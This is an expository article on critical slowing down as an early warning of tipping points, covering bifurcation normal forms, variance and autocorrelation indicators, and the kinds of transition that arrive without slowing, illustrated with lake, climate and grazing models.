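# Critical slowing down as an early warning of tipping points

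## Tipping points and the idea of slowing recovery

Critical slowing down occurs when a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a point where its present state becomes unstable. Physicists were studying the effect in magnets and fluids by the 1950s. Since the early 2000s, researchers in climate science and ecology, and later in medicine and finance, have looked for it as a warning of tipping points. A tipping point is a threshold past which a small further change in conditions moves a system to a different state.

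Tipping points are hard to predict because a system close to one may look much as it always has, and models of complex systems are seldom accurate enough to locate the threshold. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), the review that popularized slowing recovery as a warning sign, made both points. Slowing recovery could help because it affects how a system fluctuates even while its average condition barely moves, and researchers can look for it without knowing the system's equations.

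### A lake that can be clear or turbid

In a shallow lake with clear water and plants growing on the bottom, the amount of algae can be used to describe the lake's present condition, or state. A disturbance, such as a warm week or a storm that stirs up mud, briefly moves the state away from its usual value. A healthy lake then recovers. Extra algae soon run short of nutrients, which the bottom plants also take up, and the tiny animals that graze on algae multiply. Ecologists call this a restoring (or negative) feedback, because a rise in algae sets off effects that bring algae down again.

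If fertiliser washes in from the surrounding fields, a little more each year, the lake's nutrient load slowly rises. This load is the control parameter, the outside condition whose slow change pushes the system towards a threshold. For years the changes are small. The water dims slightly and the plants grow less well, but blooms still die back. Past a certain load, a different feedback dominates. Algae shade the plants, the plants die, bare mud mixes into the water, and the cloudier water kills more plants. This positive feedback amplifies the change that started it, and the lake turns turbid quickly, although the last year's increase in fertiliser was no larger than the one before.

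Removing that last addition does not clear the water, because the plants that held the mud down are gone. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the lake turns turbid when the load passes 100 units and clears again only when it falls below 50. At 70 units the lake can be clear or turbid, and either condition will persist, so the two are called alternative stable states. Which state the lake is in depends on its past condition, an effect called hysteresis. Hysteresis explains much of the interest in early warning, because a manager who acts at 95 units has far less fertiliser to remove than one who acts at 105.

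### The ball in the flattening bowl

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024), a review of two decades of this research, explains the slowing with a ball in a bowl. The ball's position represents the state of the lake, and the steepness of the sides represents the strength of the restoring feedbacks. A disturbance pushes the ball up one side, and it rolls back without overshooting, as if the bowl were full of honey. The shallower the sides, the more slowly the ball returns. A second bowl, across a ridge from the first, represents the turbid state.

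As nutrients rise, the first bowl flattens and the ridge comes closer. Eventually the bottom of the bowl and the top of the ridge meet and vanish, and the ball can rest only in the second bowl. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation. A bifurcation is any value of the control parameter at which a system's stable states appear, vanish or change stability. Global Tipping Points (2023) notes that this picture holds only if conditions change slowly enough for the ball to stay near the bottom of its bowl as the bowl changes shape. It also cautions that a random disturbance may throw the ball over the ridge before the bowl has gone flat.

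As the system nears a tipping point, the floor of the bowl flattens, so the ball returns more slowly. The ridge also moves closer, so a smaller push will carry the ball across. The closer ridge is the danger, but small fluctuations around the bottom reveal only the flatter floor. Slow recovery is therefore an indirect measure of the distance to the ridge, and it works only as long as the two changes happen together. In the simple model that Scheffer and colleagues work through, the recovery rate is proportional to the distance between the stable state and the ridge. They report that in more realistic models the rate still falls as that distance shrinks, often almost in proportion.

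The most direct test would be to push the system gently and time its return. This is feasible in a laboratory tank but impractical for most natural systems. Dakos and colleagues add that the test requires a well-defined push and a known resting state, which field data often lack. But weather and other chance events disturb a lake all the time, and slow recovery changes the resulting fluctuations.

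Suppose a healthy lake loses half of any surplus algae each week. Three weeks after a bloom, an eighth of the surplus remains. If rising nutrients slow the recovery so that the lake loses only a tenth each week, nearly three quarters of the surplus remains after three weeks. Each weekly measurement then resembles the one before it more closely, so the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each measurement and the next, rises towards 1.

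Disturbances also accumulate, because new ones arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. The amount of algae reflects the last few weeks of weather in the fast lake and the last few months in the slow one. Good and bad weeks partly cancel, but a sum of many random disturbances varies more than a sum of few, so the variance rises too. Scheffer and colleagues show both effects in a simulated population under harvest. With light harvesting, the population's standard deviation was 0.016 and the correlation between successive states was 0.76. When heavier harvesting brought the population near its tipping point, these rose to 0.091 and 0.90.

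An early warning signal is a statistic whose trend researchers take as a sign of an approaching transition. The two they use most are autocorrelation and variance. Variance is easier to misread because it also rises when the weather becomes rougher, even if the system is not slowing down. This is one reason researchers often report it alongside autocorrelation. In principle, slowing could even lower variance, since a sluggish system follows its surroundings less closely, but variance usually rises in the models that Scheffer and colleagues discuss.

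### From magnets to lakes and oceans

The idea of slowing recovery began with phase transitions, such as the loss of magnetism in iron heated past a certain temperature. Shang-keng Ma's textbook on critical phenomena explains the slowing intuitively. Each atom in a magnet has a spin, a tiny magnetic direction, and near the transition the spins group into large patches that point mostly the same way. Heat flips individual spins at random, so a large patch takes a long time to turn over.

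Theories of this slow relaxation go back at least to 1954, when Van Hove published work on how magnets scatter neutrons, and Landau and Khalatnikov a paper on the absorption of sound near a transition. Donos and Kailidis (2023), in *Nearly Critical Superfluids in Keldysh-Schwinger Formalism*, place these among the beginnings of the conventional theory of critical slowing down, in which the rate at which a disturbance dies away falls to zero at the transition. Hatta and Shibuya (1978) observed the effect experimentally in a nickel-manganese alloy, whose electrical resistance took longer to settle the nearer the temperature was to the transition point. Below the transition, their relaxation times agreed with those Collins and Teh had obtained earlier by a different method, neutron diffraction.

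Donos and Kailidis note that the conventional theory fits only a limited range of real materials, and that later theories had to account for other slowly changing quantities in the same material. The physicist Bertrand Halperin, a founder of the later theory, recounts in *Theory of dynamic critical phenomena* (2019) how physicists of the 1960s and 1970s sorted materials into "universality classes", whose members behave alike near a transition whatever their microscopic details. Two materials with the same properties at rest can still change over time in different ways, which puts them in different classes. So even in physics, where the idea is oldest, microscopic details can be ignored only within a class, and physicists have to establish which class a material belongs to.

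Ecologists and engineers came to the subject from the mathematics of bifurcations. In a 1981 book on catastrophe theory, Gilmore used the phrase "catastrophe flags" for signs that an abrupt shift is near, and Kéfi and colleagues (2013) later applied it to ecosystems. Wissel brought slow recovery into ecology in 1984 with a general law for how the return time grows as a population approaches a threshold. Wissel proposed measuring return times at several levels of harvesting and extrapolating to find the threshold. Preliminary experiments on rotifers, microscopic animals that live in water, agreed well with the law.

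Few people followed this up at the time. When Dakos and colleagues searched the literature from 1960 to 2004 for work on warnings of tipping points, they found 11 publications, of which one concerned bifurcations. (Their search left out the term "phase transition", and with it most of the physics.)

Climate scientists revived the idea. In *Detection of climate system bifurcations by degenerate fingerprinting*, Held and Kleinen (2004) studied the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Fresh water entering the North Atlantic weakens the circulation and, in many models, can shut it down. They ran a simplified climate model for 50,000 simulated years while carbon dioxide rose from 280 to 800 parts per million, until the circulation collapsed. Its strength declined along a nearly straight line, so that record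 alone would have given no warning. Held and Kleinen instead computed the lag-1 autocorrelation of the pattern of Atlantic salinity that varied most. The values were noisy but drifted upwards, and a line fitted to them reached 1 at about the time of the collapse, within the margin of error.

That was a good result, but it came from a test in which the researchers already knew the answer. They acknowledged that real data would add problems: the system might be too far from its threshold for the approximation to hold, ancient records cover only part of the ocean, and measurements contain errors. *A modified method for detecting incipient bifurcations in a dynamical system* (Livina and Lenton, 2007) changed how the decay is estimated to better handle climate records, in which fluctuations tend to have long-lasting correlations.

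In 2009 Scheffer and colleagues, including Held, published a review that covered lakes, past climates, fish stocks, asthma attacks, epileptic seizures and financial markets. They proposed that one family of signals might warn of tipping points in all of them.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

The strong claim is that slowing recovery warns of a tipping point in any kind of system. Scheffer and colleagues come close to this when they write that systems near a critical point share generic properties "regardless of differences in the details of each system". Wagener, in *Regime shifts*, likewise calls the lengthening return time near a catastrophic shift a universal fact, but immediately adds a caution about some classes of system.

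A theorem shows that any continuous model approaching a fold bifurcation must slow down, but it can't establish whether a given lake or market is approaching one. The 2009 review lists ways the signal can fail. A rare extreme event may knock a system into another state without a gradual approach, or outside conditions may change quickly and permanently. The signal can also appear before a threshold that leads to no abrupt shift.

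The weaker claim, which accounts for these failures, is that rising autocorrelation and variance warn of some transitions under certain conditions. The transition must be a suitable kind of bifurcation, the control parameter must change slowly compared with the system's recovery, and the disturbances must be small and keep roughly the same character throughout. This claim is much easier to defend but less convenient, because observers must know something about the system before trusting the signal, whereas the original appeal was that they could do without such knowledge.

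Scheffer and colleagues also suggest the reverse inference, that if similar signals appear before shifts in very different systems, those shifts may all be related to bifurcations. This seems unsafe because, as Dakos and colleagues stress, smooth and reversible transitions produce the same signals, so finding a signal does not show what kind of change is coming.

### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about early warnings comes from treating three questions as one: whether slowing occurs in the system at all, whether it can be measured with the available data, and whether measuring it predicts anything. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A lake's recovery may be slowing, but one sample each summer is far too few to show it. Or an excellent record may show obvious slowing, but the lake stays clear because the farms upstream change their practices.

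Controlled experiments had already shown slowing at bifurcations in lasers and nerve cells when the 2009 review appeared. The review left open whether systems as complicated as a climate or an ecosystem would behave the same way.

Recovery rates are hard to measure because estimating them requires long records. Under Held and Kleinen's formula, a record must be at least 50 recovery times long to estimate the rate with an error of one fifth. Recovery took around 500 years in their simulated Atlantic, so the record would need to cover around 25,000 years. A 10,000-year record, roughly the span since the last ice age, would give an error of about a third, which they judged good enough to be useful. The required record also gets longer as the tipping point approaches, because recovery takes longer.

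The evidence on prediction is the hardest to interpret. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. Yet Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that applied indicators to real data, of which 67.8% reported success, 3.4% reported failure, and most of the rest reported mixed results. They advise caution about that success rate. Journals favour positive results, and most of the studies looked back at transitions already known to have happened. Examining the years before a lake turned turbid can show whether its recovery slowed first, but not how many other lakes slowed in the same way and stayed clear.

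## Why recovery slows near a bifurcation whatever the system is made of

A one-line equation is enough to derive the slowing that the ball in the flattening bowl illustrates. It is the normal form of the fold bifurcation, meaning the simplest equation that behaves like every system close to a fold:

dx/dt = μ − x²

Here x is the state of the system and dx/dt is its rate of change. The control parameter μ is zero at the threshold. For the lake, μ would be the amount of fertiliser the water could still take before turning turbid, so μ falls as the nutrient load rises.

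### The fold, worked through

The state stops changing where x² equals μ, which happens at x = √μ and at x = −√μ. Just above √μ, x² is larger than μ and x falls back. Just below, x² is smaller and x rises. So √μ is a stable state, like the bottom of the bowl. The same check at −√μ shows that small departures grow, which makes it the top of the ridge. As μ shrinks, the two states approach each other, and at μ = 0 they meet and vanish. For negative μ, x falls without limit. (In a real lake, other feedbacks would stop the fall in the second bowl, but a normal form covers only the neighbourhood of the threshold.)

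Now suppose a disturbance moves the state a small distance y away from √μ. Putting x = √μ + y into the equation gives

dy/dt = −2√μ · y − y²

When y is small, y² is far smaller, so we can drop it. This step, called linearising, leaves dy/dt = −ky with k = 2√μ. The disturbance dies away as e^(−kt), where k is the recovery rate and 1/k is the recovery time, in which a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its initial size. As μ goes to zero, so does k. The distance from the stable state to the ridge is also 2√μ, which is why Scheffer and colleagues found the recovery rate proportional to that distance in their simple model.

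The simplest way to represent weather and other chance disturbances is white noise, a stream of random pushes in which each push is unrelated to the ones before. Let σ be the strength of the noise, so that the pushes add σ² to the variance of y in each unit of time. Recovery removes variance at 2k times its current level, because y shrinks at the rate k and variance depends on the square of y. Gains and losses balance when

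variance = σ²/(2k)

The autocorrelation takes one more step. Between one measurement and the next, a time Δt later, a fraction e^(−kΔt) of any deviation survives. The pushes that arrive in between have nothing to do with the earlier deviation, so they add no correlation. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore

autocorrelation = e^(−kΔt)

Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020), in *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, list both formulas, along with the matching ones for other bifurcations. With σ = 0.02 and one measurement per unit of time, they give these values for the fold:

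| μ | Recovery rate k | Recovery time 1/k | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.0005 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.82 |

Much of the rise in variance comes late. The variance has only doubled when the system is three quarters of the way from μ = 1 to the threshold, but it reaches ten times its starting value at 99% of the way. By then, the distance to the ridge has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, while a typical fluctuation has grown from 0.01 to about 0.03. So a chance escape over the ridge becomes a real possibility before the system reaches the threshold.

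The autocorrelation also depends on how often the system is measured. With ten measurements per unit of time, it would start at 0.82, because neighbouring values resemble each other even far from the bifurcation, and end at 0.98. With one measurement every ten units, it would stay near zero for most of the approach and end at only 0.14. A single autocorrelation value therefore means little by itself, and values should be compared only within a series measured at a fixed interval.

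The variance stays finite at the threshold. The formulas make it infinite because their derivation rests on two approximations that fail there. One is linearising, which requires fluctuations much smaller than the distance to the ridge. The other is treating μ as constant. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing a slowly changing system with a sequence of "frozen" ones, which works if conditions change slowly compared with the system's dynamics. Near a threshold the system becomes slow, so any steady drift in conditions is eventually too fast for this approximation.

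Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, gives the size of the region around a fold where the control parameter can no longer be treated as frozen. If the parameter drifts at speed ε relative to the state, the region extends to μ of about ε^(2/3), or roughly 0.002 for a drift of 0.0001 per unit of time. Kuehn points out that a system inside this region is extremely close to jumping, so a warning would come too late to be of much use.

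### Other ways to lose stability

A stable state can end in ways other than a fold. The table gives the normal forms of four common bifurcations, where μ is the distance left to the threshold.

| Bifurcation | Normal form | Recovery rate | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | dx/dt = μ − x² | 2√μ | The state vanishes and the system jumps |
| Transcritical | dx/dt = μx − x² | μ | The state meets another one, which takes over as the stable state |
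| Pitchfork | dx/dt = −μx − x³, or −μx + x³ | μ | The state splits gradually into two (−x³), or the system jumps (+x³) |
| Hopf | dr/dt = −μr − r³, or −μr + r³, with rotation at speed ω | μ | Oscillations of size r start small (−r³), or the system jumps (+r³) |

Extinction under steady grazing is a transcritical bifurcation. If sparse plants grow at a rate r and animals eat a fraction c of them per unit of time, the plants persist as long as c is below r, and their recovery rate is r − c. A pitchfork bifurcation requires some symmetry, as when a straight rod under a growing load can buckle equally well to the left or the right. A Hopf bifurcation turns a steady state into a cycle. In a standard predator-prey model, for example, more food for the prey can replace steady populations with repeated booms and crashes.

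Linearising works as before. In the transcritical case the stable state is x = μ, and substituting x = μ + y into the equation gives dy/dt = −μy − y², so k = μ. For the pitchfork the stable state is zero, and the first term of the equation gives the recovery rate directly. The variance is again σ²/(2k), but it rises much more steeply than for the fold. With the same noise and sampling interval, as μ falls from 1 to 0.01, the recovery time grows from 1 to 100, the variance from 0.0002 to 0.02 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.99.

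The exponent relating the recovery rate to the distance from the threshold, μ, depends on the type of bifurcation. Halving μ halves the recovery rate in the transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf cases, but lowers it by only 29% for a fold. In Kuehn's general result, the variance grows as 1/√μ before a fold and as 1/μ before a transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation. The warning signal therefore builds up more slowly before a fold, which is a disadvantage for early warning because the fold is the standard model of sudden collapse.

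Near a Hopf bifurcation, a disturbed system oscillates around its resting state, and the oscillations die away at the rate μ. Bury and colleagues show that the autocorrelation between values a time τ apart is e^(−μτ)cos(ωτ), where ω is the angular frequency of the oscillation. Because of the cosine, autocorrelation can fall as recovery slows, instead of rising. For example, in a population approaching a yearly cycle, as the recovery rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per month, the autocorrelation between samples one month apart rises from 0.53 to 0.78. Between samples six months apart, it falls from −0.05 to −0.55, because a high count tends to be followed by a low one half a cycle later. Bury and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether autocorrelation rises or falls before oscillations begin, and they recommend computing it at several intervals.

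### Why the details drop out

None of the equations above mentions algae, grazers or mud. To see why a real system should obey them, take any smooth law of motion for a single variable. At a fold, the stable and unstable states have just met, so the speed of change is zero there and so is its slope with respect to the state. Expand the law around that point for small changes, and the lowest-order terms left are one proportional to the distance d to the threshold and one proportional to the square of the state's displacement. If z is that displacement, the law becomes

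dz/dt = a·d − b·z²

for some positive numbers a and b. All other terms are smaller close to the threshold. The recovery rate is now 2√(a·b·d), so every fold has the same square root, and the biology or chemistry affects only a and b. The argument needs the curvature b to be different from zero, which holds unless a second condition happens to cancel it.

A model of overgrazing shows how well this works. Plants with biomass V grow at the rate V(1 − V/10), and animals eat them at the rate cV²/(V² + 1), where the control parameter c is the maximum grazing rate. These rates look nothing like μ − x², but the plants still collapse through a fold, at c ≈ 2.604. The recovery rate is 0.78, 0.47, 0.19 and 0.04 at c = 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.6. From c = 1 to c = 2.6, the distance to the threshold shrinks about 370-fold and the recovery rate about 20-fold, close to the square root of 370.

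A lake or a climate has many variables that affect each other, but near a resting state one can usually split a small disturbance into parts that evolve independently, each along its own direction (an eigenvector) and at its own rate (given by an eigenvalue). The state is stable as long as every part decays. As the control parameter changes, the decay rates change smoothly, and stability ends when the first of them reaches zero. Two unrelated rates would reach zero together only by coincidence, so near the bifurcation one part decays very slowly while the rest decay at their usual speed. Oscillating parts come in pairs with a common decay rate, so a Hopf bifurcation has two slow directions.

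The fast parts then follow the slow one. Consider two variables with

dx/dt = μ − xy and dy/dt = 10(x − y)

The second variable, y, closes most of its gap with the first, x, in about a tenth of a unit of time. If x is changing slowly, y stays nearly equal to x, and replacing y with x turns the first equation into the normal form of the fold. This approximation is rough at μ = 1, where the exact recovery rate of the slower component is 2.30 and the normal form gives 2. At μ = 0.01, the exact rate is 0.202 and the normal form gives 0.2.

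*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* gives the general theorem that, close to a bifurcation, a system with many dimensions settles into a space with few, where it behaves like the normal form. Mathematicians call this centre-manifold reduction, after the curve or surface on which the slow motion takes place. In a numerical example from *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (2025), describing the system's slow motion far from the threshold took two independent coordinates. Close to the threshold, the second coordinate had become almost exactly a quadratic function of the first, so one was enough.

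The theorem does not specify how close to the bifurcation a system must be before the slowing is noticeable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that when a fold sits inside a larger system, variance and autocorrelation may rise only very near the threshold, much later than a one-variable model would suggest, even though the tipping mechanism is the same. To detect the slowing, an observer also has to measure a quantity that changes along the slow direction.

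Conversely, away from the threshold, variance can rise without recovery slowing. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, study a two-variable system in which a disturbance can grow for a while before it dies away. They changed how strongly the variables amplify each other while keeping every recovery rate fixed. The variance still rose by three orders of magnitude, and the lag-1 autocorrelation reached 0.9997. The formula σ²/(2k) therefore assumes a single slow direction, and a record of rising variance can't confirm that assumption.

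### The same curve on different scales

All folds share the square root, but a and b differ from one system to the next, so the same recovery rate can correspond to different distances from the threshold. Suppose two lakes both have a recovery rate of 0.2. If a·b is 1 in the first lake and 0.01 in the second, the first is 0.01 units of nutrient load from its threshold and the second is 1 unit away. Their records would show the same recovery time and, with the same noise, the same variance and autocorrelation.

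Wissel's extrapolation can work because measurements at several known values of the control parameter can supply the missing scale. For a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero at the threshold. In the overgrazing model, a line through the squared recovery rates at c = 1 and c = 2 reaches zero at 2.58, very near the true threshold of 2.604. But this calculation works only if one knows that a fold is coming. Someone who expected a transcritical bifurcation would extrapolate the rate itself and get 3.54, far past the collapse.

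Noisy data make tipping points harder to detect and forecast. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) fits a curve of the form (threshold − control parameter)^(−γ) to the variance, plotted against the control parameter. The method raises an alarm when this curve fits much better than a straight line, then reports where the curve would become infinite. Masuda ran it 100 times on each of several simulated systems, with 100 measurements at each value of the control parameter.

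In the overgrazing model, the method raised an alarm in 99 runs, and its average estimate of the threshold was 2.55. In a predator–prey model approaching a Hopf bifurcation, it raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but only 21% of the estimates were off by no more than a tenth of the explored range, compared with 91% for overgrazing. When the alarm came early, the estimated threshold also tended to be too near. In principle, the fitted γ should be a half for a fold and one for the other bifurcations, but it varied so much between runs that Masuda did not try to use it to distinguish them. These simulations had a known control parameter, which most field studies lack.

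### When the system is spread out in space

Centre-manifold reduction needs a gap in recovery rate between the slowest direction and all the others. A small, well-mixed lake has such a gap, but a long coastline or a forest may not. In a row of patches of water that each recover at the rate μ and exchange algae with their neighbours, a bloom in one patch fades quickly because the algae spread out. A bloom along the entire coast has nowhere to spread and fades only at the rate μ. Blooms can have any width between these extremes, and the wide ones fade almost as slowly as the one that covers the whole coast. As μ shrinks, many directions therefore slow together, and their recovery rates form what mathematicians call a continuous spectrum.

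The signal then depends on where and how one measures. In the simplest linear version of this model, the variance in a single patch grows as 1/√μ in one dimension, grows logarithmically in two, and stays finite in three. The average over the whole system still has a variance proportional to 1/μ. Kuehn and Romano (2018), in *Scaling Laws and Warning Signs for Bifurcations of SPDEs*, extended the theory of warning signs to systems with a continuous spectrum. Bernuzzi, Düx and Kuehn (2023), in *Early-Warning Signs for SPDEs with Continuous Spectrum*, studied how fast the variance grows in these systems and proved an upper limit on the rate in two and three dimensions.

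Stronger interactions change the exponents further. The best-studied case is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. In mean-field theory, which approximates each spin as responding to the average of all the others, the loss of magnetism is a pitchfork bifurcation. Hagstrom and Levin (2021) show in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* that, under this approximation, the recovery time grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical temperature.

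Real spins form the slow patches in Ma's explanation because they respond to their neighbours. These patches control the recovery, but the average over all the spins hides them. On a two-dimensional grid, their typical width, the correlation length, grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical temperature. The recovery time grows faster, as the correlation length to the power z. *Critical dynamical behavior of the Ising model* (2023) cites a value of 2.1665 for z, which Nightingale and Blöte computed. Coming ten times closer to the transition therefore makes recovery about 147 times slower, whereas mean-field theory predicts a factor of ten.

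A normal form's exponent can be wrong for a large spatial system even when the system does slow down, but the direction of the trend is more robust. *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* (2025) finds that almost any quantity measured in such a system will show rising variance before a bifurcation. It also cautions that a system with no bifurcation can produce the same signs if the noise acting on it gradually becomes more correlated in time. Increasingly long droughts, for example, could produce these signs in a forest whose own recovery has not changed.

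### Slowing before harmless changes

The recovery rate depends only on the shape of the bottom of the bowl, while what happens after the threshold depends on the landscape further out. In a pitchfork bifurcation with −x³ in the equation, the state splits into two that drift apart gradually, and restoring the old conditions brings them back together. With +x³, the system jumps away. Linearising removes the cubic term, so the recovery rate is μ in both cases. In a Hopf bifurcation, too, recovery slows in the same way to first order whether small oscillations or an abrupt departure follows.

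The study of slowing began partly with the magnetic transition in heated iron, which is smooth and reversible. Hagstrom and Levin point to an apparent paradox, because sudden collapses look more like freezing, an abrupt transition, and abrupt transitions have no precursors in the standard equilibrium theory. Water can freeze once ice becomes the more favourable state, and at that temperature the energy well holding the liquid has not changed shape. They answer that slowing returns if the old state persists beyond this point until it becomes unstable itself. Physicists call that limit the spinodal, and in mean-field theory it is a fold.

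Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, tested this in ecological models. They varied the maximum biomass the land could support in the overgrazing model. At 10, the value used above, the vegetation collapses through a fold. At 5.2 it declines steeply but continuously, and the recovery rate drops almost to zero. At 2 it declines gently, with no bifurcation. Variability and autocorrelation rose along the way in all three cases, though less steeply at 2. Warning signals also rose in models with transcritical and Hopf bifurcations, and peaked at the threshold.

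In the gentle case, the recovery rate is 1 without grazing, falls to 0.5 when the maximum grazing rate reaches 1, and then rises as grazing increases further. Over that fall, under constant noise, the variance doubles and the lag-1 autocorrelation climbs from 0.37 to 0.61. Many worried observers would take proportional changes of this size, or even smaller ones, for the start of an approach to collapse, although the recovery rate never gets near zero here.

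A small change to a model can remove its threshold but leave the slowing. Adding a steady trickle of immigrants, i, to the transcritical equation gives dx/dt = μx − x² + i. The population then declines smoothly as μ falls through zero, and its recovery rate is √(μ² + 4i), which never drops below 2√i. With i = 0.01 the lowest rate is 0.2, so this population, which has no threshold, can recover as slowly as a system that has gone 99% of the way from μ = 1 to a fold.

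Kéfi and colleagues add that the standard signals give no absolute measure of when a change will come. Other evidence can sometimes show what kind of change it will be. Before a transcritical bifurcation, the population declines towards zero. Before a Hopf bifurcation, disturbances cause fading oscillations, which Bury and colleagues could recognise from the frequencies in a simulated record. In a fish-like population model, their method correctly distinguished a coming fold from coming oscillations in 98 of 100 runs for each. It could not separate a fold from a transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation, because all three have the same formulas when written in terms of k.

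The shape of the rise in variance may also help to distinguish systems approaching a bifurcation from those that are not. In the gentle overgrazing case, the variance tended to rise, but Masuda's method raised no alarm in any of 100 runs because the rise never accelerated as it does before a bifurcation. This acceleration cannot be used to distinguish a coming collapse from a harmless bifurcation, since it occurs before both.

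Slowing is useful to know about even when no collapse is coming. Kéfi and colleagues suggest treating it as a general sign that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance. A fish stock that now takes five years to recover from a bad season, instead of one, is more likely to face another bad season before it has recovered.

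## Transitions that come without slowing

A fish stock can collapse even when it recovers quickly. Slowing precedes a collapse only when the old state loses its stability gradually, and many abrupt changes happen while the old state is still stable. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by a bifurcation, by random noise, and by conditions that change too fast for the system to follow, and illustrates all three in one simple model of the Earth's energy balance. Later work added sudden shocks, chaos and chains of tipping systems. Researchers have also found bifurcations where recovery slows, but not in the quantities people usually measure.

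### Jumps caused by noise

In a noise-induced transition, random fluctuations carry the ball over the ridge while the bowl still has a bottom. The average time this takes depends on the strength of the noise, σ, and the height of the ridge, which is (4/3)μ^(3/2) for the fold. A standard approximation, Kramers' formula, gives

mean escape time ≈ (π/√μ) · e^(8μ^(3/2)/(3σ²))

With σ = 0.1 and one measurement per unit of time, the approach to the fold looks like this:

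| μ | Recovery time | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Mean escape time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.45 | about 200 million |
| 0.09 | 1.7 | 0.55 | about 14,000 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.67 | about 130 |

The recovery time doubles from the first row to the last, while the escape time falls by a factor of more than a million. Chekroun and Lucarini therefore argue that loss of recovery and risk of escape are separate quantities. The recovery rate scales with the square root of μ, while the escape time depends exponentially on μ^(3/2).

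Suppose μ drifts down by 0.0001 per unit of time. By Kramers' formula, about 60% of such systems would jump before μ reached 0.04. Recovery slows as μ falls, so an observer might see a trend. But under Held and Kleinen's rule of 50 recovery times, estimating the recovery rate to within a fifth at μ = 0.04 would take 125 time units, and at that value the system lasts only about 130 on average before jumping.

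If conditions are constant, there isn't even a trend. A system held at μ = 0.09 jumps after 14,000 time units on average, and its recovery rate is 0.6 from beginning to end. (Whether the abrupt climate jumps of the last ice age were of this kind is disputed.)

Some researchers hoped that chance jumps between stable states might still give a warning. In earlier simulations, Boettiger and Hastings had selected runs that ended in such a jump and found that variance and autocorrelation often rose just beforehand. The ecologist John Drake suggested using this pattern for forecasts. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings replied by simulating a system with only one stable state, and so nowhere to jump. From thousands of runs, they kept the few hundred with an unusually large excursion, about 3.6 standard deviations from the resting state. Variance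 and autocorrelation tended to rise before these excursions too.

Their explanation is that large excursions are rare but fast. The wait for an excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, while its duration grows only with the logarithm of its size. During an excursion, successive steps mostly go in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation, and the system moves unusually far, which raises the variance. The apparent warning is therefore the first part of the excursion. In a forest, a fast excursion may take decades, so there could still be time to act on the warning, but the pattern does not show whether the system will cross a ridge or turn back.

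### Conditions that change too fast

A rate-induced transition needs neither noise nor a bifurcation in the usual sense. Take a fold whose bowl slides sideways without changing shape:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

The bottom of the bowl is at x = −λ − √μ and the ridge at x = −λ + √μ. If λ is held at any fixed value, the state is stable and its recovery rate is 2√μ. Now let λ rise at a steady speed r. The ball's position relative to the bowl is y = x + λ, and it obeys

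dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

When the bowl's speed r is below μ, the ball settles partway up the side, at y = −√(μ − r), and moves along with the bowl. When r exceeds μ, the ball has no place to settle and goes over the ridge. With μ = 1, shifting the bowl three units at speed 0.5 does not cause tipping, but a long enough shift at speed 1.1 does.

One proposed real-world example is the "compost bomb", in which peat soil releases a burst of carbon. In a model that Wieczorek and colleagues studied, the soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature, but warming faster than a critical rate sets off the burst.

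Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason to expect the usual indicators to warn of such events, since the bowl keeps its shape. But the equation for y suggests that recovery would slow, just as it does before an ordinary fold, if the speed r increased slowly enough. A ball that lags behind the bottom sits where the bowl curves less, and its recovery rate there, 2√(μ − r), goes to zero as r approaches μ.

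*Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) examines a brief burst of fast change. With μ = 1, λ shifts by three units, its speed rising smoothly to about 2.8 and then falling. Without noise, the system survives because the fast part is short, even though the peak speed is far above the limit of 1 for steady change. With weak noise, about 36% of runs escaped. When the shift was fastest, the autocorrelation had only just started to rise and the variance had not yet risen noticeably. Escape was most likely about 1.5 time units later, by which time both had increased. The signal lagged behind the change in conditions but still came before most of the escapes.

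This reply shows that a signal can exist, but not that anyone could use it. The delay of 1.5 time units is only three recovery times in this model. Ritchie and Sieber also calculated the indicators from the full probability distribution at each moment, which is equivalent to observing a huge number of identical systems at once. An observer with one peat bog would have far too little data. An indicator that accounts for the changing conditions as well as the system's fluctuations might help. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tests this approach on simulated systems.

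### Shocks and step changes

A single large disturbance can abruptly push a system into a different state. Hastings and colleagues give the example of the object that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and contributed to a mass extinction. No analysis of the climate's earlier fluctuations could have predicted the impact. They expect tipping caused by such shocks to matter more as extreme weather becomes more frequent and severe.

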